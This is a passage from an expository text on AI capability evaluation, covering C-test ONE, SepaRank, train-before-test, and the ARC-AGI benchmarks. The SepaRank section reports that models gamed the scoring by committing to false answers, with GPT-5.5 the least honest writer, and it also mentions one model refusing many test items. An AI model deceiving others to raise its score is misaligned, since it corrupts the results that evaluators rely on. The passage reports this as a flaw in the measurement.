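The evaluator can also ask a language model to judge how demanding an item is. For *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate benchmark items from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. An IRT-based method they used for comparison needed 319 earlier models' answers to every item. The ratings don't require any earlier models' answers, so they are available for a new benchmark from the first day.

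A rating of 4 for reasoning still has to be converted into a difficulty on the ability scale. Bean and colleagues gave the model under test a varied sample of items and fitted a curve for each demand scale, showing how the model's success fell as demand rose. To make the curves fall, they added artificial failures at a demand of 20, far above the real maximum of 5. They combined the curves with a weighted average of the sampled answers. Using 0.25 percent of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, they predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points.

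Difficulty values set this way depend on the judgement of one model, GPT-4o, rather than on earlier models' results. GPT-4o may misjudge what an item requires if it cannot solve the item itself.

### The original C-test

Difficulty can also come from the way an item is made. The items of the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, are letter series generated by short computer programs. The difficulty of a series is a quantity named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

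Kt = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here p is a program that produces the series, ℓ is its length in bits and τ is the number of steps it takes to run. The minimum is over all such programs. The formula reflects how long a systematic search would take. There are about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so running each for τ steps takes up to about 2^ℓ × τ steps. For a program of 10 bits that runs for 8 steps, that is 2^13 steps, and Kt is 13. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps in the search. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives examples of series with difficulties of 9, 12 and 14.

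Each series must also have only one reasonable continuation. The C-test excludes *a, b, b, c, c*, for example. If the pattern is one *a*, two *b*s and three *c*s, the next letter is *c*. If it is one *a* and then two of every other letter, the next is *d*. The programs that generate these two patterns are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly right.

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. But the programs used to measure a series' complexity ran on a very simple imaginary computer with no knowledge of the world. A program for a series based on the months of the year would have had to spell out every name, so the series would have counted as extremely complex.

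### C-test ONE

In C-test ONE, the new version from 2026, a language model replaces that simple computer, and a pattern is a description in ordinary words. The cost of a description is the number of bits needed to encode it, given the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A word with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. The probabilities take account of the terms already shown, so a description that those terms make more predictable costs less. The difficulty is then

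Kt = min [cost of the description + log₂ (tokens used to continue the sequence)]

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model writes, including its reasoning.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, wrote the patterns and worked out their terms. Each item then had to pass three checks.

- **Validity:** repeated attempts to follow the description had to give the same sequence.
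- **One continuation:** Gemini also wrote rival patterns that fitted the visible terms but continued them differently. The item passed only if every rival cost at least a set margin more than the intended pattern. That margin is the cost of adding the simplest exception to a rule.
- **Certification:** a small model, in the main experiment Qwen3-14B, had to continue the sequence correctly from the visible terms and a description or hint.

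The certifying model can be much weaker than the systems being tested because it only has to follow a pattern that someone else has found. An item can therefore be given a difficulty value before any system can solve it. Of 151 items, 107 were valid, 71 of those had only one acceptable continuation, and Qwen3-14B certified 51.

### An easy sequence

One of the easier items begins

yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5

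Each term is the name of a month spelled backwards, cut to three letters and followed by the month's number. The next term is *enu6*, from June.

The shortest full description of this pattern is 128.3 bits long. The required margin is 20.6 bits, so a rival description of 148.9 bits or less would have ruled the item out. The shortest rival, which states the five terms and then continues with a constant, is 159.5 bits long, so five terms are enough to determine the continuation.

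Qwen3-14B could not continue the sequence without help. With the hint "nth month", which costs 38.4 bits, it got 4 of the next 20 terms right. With "Month names reversed", which costs 39.5 bits, it got all 20 right and used 1,792 tokens. The difficulty is therefore

39.5 + log₂ 1,792 = 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits

The hint can omit the three letters and the numbers because the visible terms already show them. The true minimum is probably slightly lower, since Hernández-Orallo did not try some hints that take fewer bits, including "Months reversed" at 38.0 bits.

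Qwen3-14B needs no hint for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The description therefore adds 0 bits to the difficulty, and all 9 bits come from the few hundred tokens the model used.

The measured difficulty depends heavily on the certifying model. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, could not continue the month sequence until they had the whole rule, so its difficulty was 113.5 bits with Qwen3-8B and 127.7 bits with Phi-4-reasoning.

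### How twelve models did

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for the next five terms. Each model had three attempts per item, and all five terms had to be right. Across the 51 certified items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. The six strongest models correctly answered 98 percent of the items below 50 bits and 19 percent of those above 190 bits.

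A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation between ability and index score was +0.76.

These results show that an evaluator can roughly predict how hard a sequence will be before testing it. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind the measure. The number of characters in Gemini's original description correlated with success at −0.68, so counting characters predicts success almost as well as the measure does. With Qwen3-8B as the certifying model, the correlation between calculated difficulty and success was only −0.53.

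The values can also be too high, because a shorter description may exist that nobody tried. Two of the ten items above 190 bits had values that high mainly because their descriptions had to spell out lists, such as the days of the week and the chess pieces. The six strongest models solved these two items on most attempts.

The search for rivals also missed some simpler readings. One item showed "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The intended pattern starts again with "mary", but the models continued the nursery rhyme, which is also a sensible answer. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51, and the correlation without them was −0.84.

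The three certifying models ranked the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But estimated abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, so a score in bits means little unless the evaluator names the certifying model and uses the same one throughout. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote and marked the items and also took the test, so the test is not fully independent of its test-takers, though Hernández-Orallo found no clear sign that this helped Gemini. Claude Fable 5.1 refused so many items that another model supplied roughly two fifths of the replies counted as Claude's.

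An adaptive version would be easy to build because every item has a difficulty value, but it would not be very precise. The fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol falls from two thirds correct at 129 bits to one third at 190, which corresponds to a discrimination of 0.023 per bit. Forty items perfectly matched to the system's ability would then give a standard error of about 14 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated ability is about 160 bits and Gemini 3.8 Flash's is 143, so giving each system a 40-item test would not reliably tell them apart.

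### Whether sequence puzzles can show breadth

The sequences draw on more varied knowledge than the number series in an IQ test. The 107 valid items have themes from 35 fields, including cooking, farming, law and folklore. The operations are less varied, with 63 items involving addition, 50 involving remainders after division and 36 involving adding up digits. A system could become very good at combining such steps without learning to do anything else.

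The code is public, and practice material would be cheap. Hernández-Orallo estimates that the Gemini calls for 100 valid items cost about $140. The rivals account for about 70 percent of the cost of generating an item, and a developer who only wanted practice sequences could leave them out. At that rate, 10,000 sequences might cost around $4,000.

The correlation with the Epoch index does not remove this concern, because it might not hold for a model that had trained on these puzzles. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad abilities. A failure does not justify assuming a broad lack of ability either, because a very capable system may still fail at something that looks obvious.

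Legg and Hutter criticised the original C-test as passive, because the test-taker looks at a finished series and never has to act, see the result and adjust. C-test ONE has the same limitation, and Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games. That would require measuring the complexity of a good strategy instead of the complexity of the game, because a game with simple rules can be very hard to play well. Even then, a developer could train a system on games from the same generator.

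### Models that write questions for each other

Another approach is SepaRank, a 2026 protocol in which language models write the questions and score points when those questions divide the other models. It has no item bank and no fixed question types.

In each turn, one model writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. The others each report a probability, p, that the committed answer is "yes". The writer's reward is the variance of these probabilities. A solver's loss is

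(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the writer committed to "yes" and 0 if it committed to "no". After each round, the program compares every model's reward and loss with those of the other models and averages the two results. The final score is the total over all rounds.

Suppose five solvers report probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for "yes". The variance is 0.15, so the writer does well. If the writer committed to "yes", the first three solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. A question such as "Am I thinking of an even number?" should earn the writer nothing, because sensible solvers all report 0.5 and the variance is zero. The rule therefore discourages questions that depend on private information, without a judge having to exclude them.

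The developers ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models from five companies. Every model wrote one question per round, and five of the others answered it. They did this once with questions in ordinary language and once with short computer programs whose output the solvers had to predict. The final scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average benchmark scores. For individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

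That is a striking result for a test with no human-written questions. But the confidence intervals were wide, and the games with ordinary questions could not separate many models with neighbouring scores. The models also ranged from the old and weak GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would put such different models in roughly the right order. They did little or no reasoning before answering, which probably explains why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did unexpectedly badly. Both improved when the developers let them reason.

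A more serious weakness is that the scoring rewards lying. In the program games, the writer's committed answer was false 13 percent of the time, and those turns scored 2.4 times as much as honest ones. A false answer may split the solvers into those who work out the program's output and those who expect a trick. GPT-5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest writer. In a later trial, solvers could see who had written each question, and some learned to predict the writer's habits. One writer kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and always committed to "yes", so a solver reported a probability of 1 regardless of the date. The score therefore partly measures how well a model deceives others and anticipates deception.

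The evaluator could easily correct this in the program games by running each program and scoring the solvers against its real output, but ordinary questions need a judge. In a 2026 framework for mathematics, tested with eight models, models also write hard questions for each other, but they can dispute the answers, and people check specific claims in the dispute. This should reduce what a model gains from false answers, but the test covers only mathematics.

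SepaRank also gives up a fixed scale. A model's score depends on its opponents, so the same model would score higher in a weaker group, and scores from two groups are not comparable. A new model has to play new games to get a score. The developers suggest a rating system like the one in chess, which would let models join later.

The protocol depends completely on the systems being tested, rather than on human question writers or earlier calibration. If the systems all share a blind spot, perhaps none of them will ask about it. Two models from one developer might also recognise each other's habits and gain an advantage.

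System N would lose points whenever another model asked about something outside its preparation, which makes SepaRank harder to prepare for than a test with five known kinds of item. But many of the questions in the trials were about minor facts, such as whether France shares a border with Brazil or whether Windsor in Ontario lies south of Detroit. A system could answer hundreds of these correctly and still fail to find a fault in unfamiliar software.

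## Equal practice and tests of learning

An evaluator who cannot stop developers from preparing their systems can try to keep that preparation from affecting the comparison. The evaluator can give every system the same practice before the test, or measure how quickly each system learns something unfamiliar.

### Training on the test task

System N's developers did what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called "training on the test task". Developers do this when they use their knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to choose training data, whether or not they use the benchmark's items. The practice breaks no rule, and developers do it to different degrees. Models released after late 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing. The lead disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) all the models on the same task data, so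 it had come mostly from better preparation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into an evaluation method. They tested 61 models, each with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Before each test, they fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's own training examples and kept the version that did best on separate validation items, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models in total.

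Without practice, Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings averaged 0.52, so they put about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order. With practice, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88 percent of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component, the usual stand-in for a general factor, explained 86 percent of the variance with practice, up from 70 percent without it. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74 to 93 percent.

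NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without offering answer options, had agreed least with the other benchmarks. Before practice, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 ranked about 50th on it, behind GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly a tenth as many parameters. After practice, Qwen1.5 ranked about 14th and GPT-2 about 49th. Qwen1.5 is very unlikely to have learned enough facts from the training examples to explain this rise. More probably, it learned what form of answer the test accepts, so "unequal preparation" here includes something as trivial as knowing the format.

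The models and benchmarks were the same in both conditions, so the rise in agreement is good evidence that unequal preparation had obscured part of what the benchmarks have in common. The 86 percent figure is less informative, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and almost any two tests will agree on models that vary so widely. The researchers had also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

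A further check makes it unlikely that fine-tuning simply created the agreement. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured how well each model, before any practice, predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. The rankings on this measure agreed with the benchmark rankings after practice at 0.78 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but at only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

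### What equal practice would do to Systems B and N

Equal practice could distinguish the two systems without new kinds of item. Suppose that thorough practice adds 1.5 points of ability on the bank's five kinds of item, and that System N, whose ability would otherwise be 0, has already had all this practice. If the evaluator then trains both systems thoroughly on those five kinds, System N stays at 1.5 while System B rises from 1.5 to 3. Two adaptive tests with a standard error of 0.3 each would show that gap clearly if the bank has items hard enough for System B.

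The result depends on how much training the evaluator provides. If that training gives System B only a quarter of the possible gain, the gap is less than 0.4 points, and two short tests could easily miss it. A developer may have trained on millions of generated questions, many more than the 50,000 examples in the experiment. Evaluators would also need to recalibrate the items' difficulties on models that had had the same practice, since an item that is hard for an unprepared model may be easy after fine-tuning.

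Access is a bigger obstacle, because the evaluator has to be able to train the system. Few developers of leading commercial models readily allow this, and many recent benchmarks come without training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by using reinforcement learning at test time, and reports a similar improvement in the agreement between two mathematics benchmarks. The method still requires changing the model, and nobody has shown that the result holds for models as large as companies' current flagships.

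The method also compares what models could do after training, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call potential, whereas most users want to know how well a model works now. They recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. Measuring potential is useful to a company choosing a model to adapt to its own insurance claims, but not if it wants the model to start handling claims tomorrow, because a model with high potential may still do the work badly today.

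### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's 2019 definition would make practice part of the measurement. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors (the relevant knowledge built into it), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Without the weights he attaches to different tasks and courses of training, his formula comes to

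intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

If two systems become equally good at number series, one after 20 examples and the other after 20 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. System N's score would shrink in proportion to its practice. In the full definition, however, Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that produce certain results, and there is no general way to find such programs. An evaluator would also need a record of everything the system had learned from.

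Chollet therefore designed a test that tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape with a colour. The test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only notions that people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry and containment. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

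For some years the design resisted practice well. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report of the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which a network trains further on the few examples in the puzzle it is solving. The 2025 winner scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent.

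The Foundation believes that leading models' scores on both tests partly reflect training on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Because a program can check answers to grid puzzles, a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, then train it on the correct solutions. The Foundation found evidence of such training when it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much it raised the model's scores.

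### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The test-taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the test-taker has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine lessons from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private games are harder, and they use different mechanics so that practice on the public ones helps less.

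The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people meeting the game for the first time. If h is the human figure for a level and a is the system's, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Squaring punishes blind trial and error, since a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take a game with five levels. A system matches the human figure on levels 1 and 4, needs a third more actions on level 2 and twice as many on level 3, and never finishes level 5. Its score is

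(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.56 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 46 percent

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who completed that level. When the Foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten finished each one, so a typical person might not finish them all.

At launch in March, the best model scored 0.5 percent. By November, leading models had reached the top of the scale. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's report.

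| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's settings | ARC-AGI-3, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

To score 100 percent, a system must complete every level of every game in about the same number of actions as the human baseline, or fewer. GPT-6.2's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already come within a tenth of a point of that score in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

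The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ in what the model can retain between moves. Under the standard settings, it carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the provider's settings, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it grows too long. The issue first came up with GPT-5.6 Sol, which, The Decoder explains, scored 7.8 percent in the official set-up because its reasoning was discarded after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

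Standard settings make the comparison between companies more even, but a system that loses the reasoning behind its last move is at an odd disadvantage in a test of learning. The column with the higher scores seems the better guide to what these systems can do. The choice of settings also changes the ranking, with GPT-6.2 first under one and Claude Fable 5.2 first under the other. An evaluator who reports an ability estimate from such a test has to say which software the model ran in.

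### Whether the games measure learning or practice

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score divides only by actions taken during the game. Two models that finish a level in the same number of moves get the same score, even if one of them has played a million similar games in training. The Foundation calls this danger domain-specific overfitting and tries to rank only general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

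Under the same standard settings, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September. Better general reasoning could explain the jump, but so could training on generated games. These are about as easy to check automatically as grid puzzles because the program detects when the player has won. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. One would hope to see a system learn this way, but it could have acquired the habit from practice on similar games.

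Work on the software around a model shows how far specific preparation can go. The Foundation hired researchers to build such software while they could see only three of the games, then tested it on others. With one team's software, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system, built around an open model, that reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system never trained on the test games, but a person supplied it with useful strategies for playing them: its agents had to try short series of moves and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices in design and training rather than to any single one.

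### A very small network that solves grid puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model is a cleaner test of whether an ARC score implies breadth, because its training is known. Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced it in 2025 in *Less is More*, which won first place for papers in that year's ARC Prize competition. The model has 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Its two-layer network repeatedly revises a set of working numbers and then its proposed answer, over up to 16 rounds of correction.

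Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network for ARC-AGI-1 on 800 puzzles from the test's public sets and 160 from a related collection. The training data included the worked examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles used to test the network. Recolouring, rotating, flipping and shifting the grids produced up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle. The network was not trained on any text. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and a version trained for ARC-AGI-2 scored 8 percent on that test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best general models, scored 37 percent and 5 percent on the same tests.

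The tiny network is a real, fully documented example of System N. An evaluator with only those scores would have ranked it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could not read a sentence or assess an insurance claim. It could not solve other kinds of puzzles without being retrained from scratch, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes.

Another design did about as well, so the result was not a fluke of the first. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small language-model architecture that learned from ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which helps explain why so little training is enough.

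Chollet's definition describes this case better than the ARC score does, because it always refers to a range of tasks. The network learned very efficiently as measured by examples, and it may deserve a high rating within the range of grid puzzles. But that range is tiny, and the 45 percent does not show efficiency over any wider one.

The scores near the top of the table all belong to large general models, and 45 percent is well below 98.5 percent, so perhaps a narrow system can only get part of the way. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker now than it was in 2025. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score. A high ARC score is still useful evidence that a model known to hold conversations and write software can also handle unfamiliar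 rules, but the evidence of its breadth comes from the conversations and the software.

### When one item is a whole game

Interactive tests are also hard to compare with a few dozen questions. A single game produces hundreds of observations, because the evaluator sees every move, but they all concern one small world. If a system misunderstands what a key does, it may waste moves on every level or never get past the second. Local independence fails by design, because the later levels are meant to depend on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

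*Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model unknown environments, reports that the 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven per game. Suppose, for illustration, that each level is an item with a = 1 and that the residuals of levels in the same game correlate at 0.5. By the earlier formula for overlapping items, a game's seven levels then carry as much information as 1.8 independent items, and all 183 levels carry as much as 44. This would give a standard error of about 0.3 if every level's difficulty matched the system's ability.

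An adaptive program can choose which game comes next, but it has little freedom inside a game. It can't send a strong system straight to level 6, because the system would not yet know the rules, so every test-taker has to play through the easy levels. Games do have advantages over multiple-choice items. Guessing hardly matters beyond the introductory levels, because the Foundation accepts a later level only if random play wins it less than once in 10,000 attempts. The number of moves also gives more information about ability than a pass or fail.

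ARC Prize spent $18,817 on GPT-6 Astra's best run over the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 a game. Ten games would cost about $3,400, and if the system finished them all, the evaluator could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail fewer than 26 percent of such games. Finishing all 55, as GPT-6.2 did, lowers that limit to 5.3 percent. The lower limit still applies only to games that one studio would make under one set of design rules, and it assumes that the 55 are a random sample of those games.

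The Foundation took care to make the games differ from one another. Its developers treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. All the games are still turn-based, take place on a coloured grid and avoid language and specialist knowledge. These restrictions make the comparison with people fairer but exclude most of what an insurance assessor has to know.

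An evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more by testing fewer levels of more games. Under the same assumptions, the first three levels of a game provide as much information as 1.5 independent items, or 86 percent of what all seven levels provide. The saving would be smaller in practice because early levels are easy and provide little information about a strong system. Stopping there would also leave out the levels that test whether the system can combine what it has learned.
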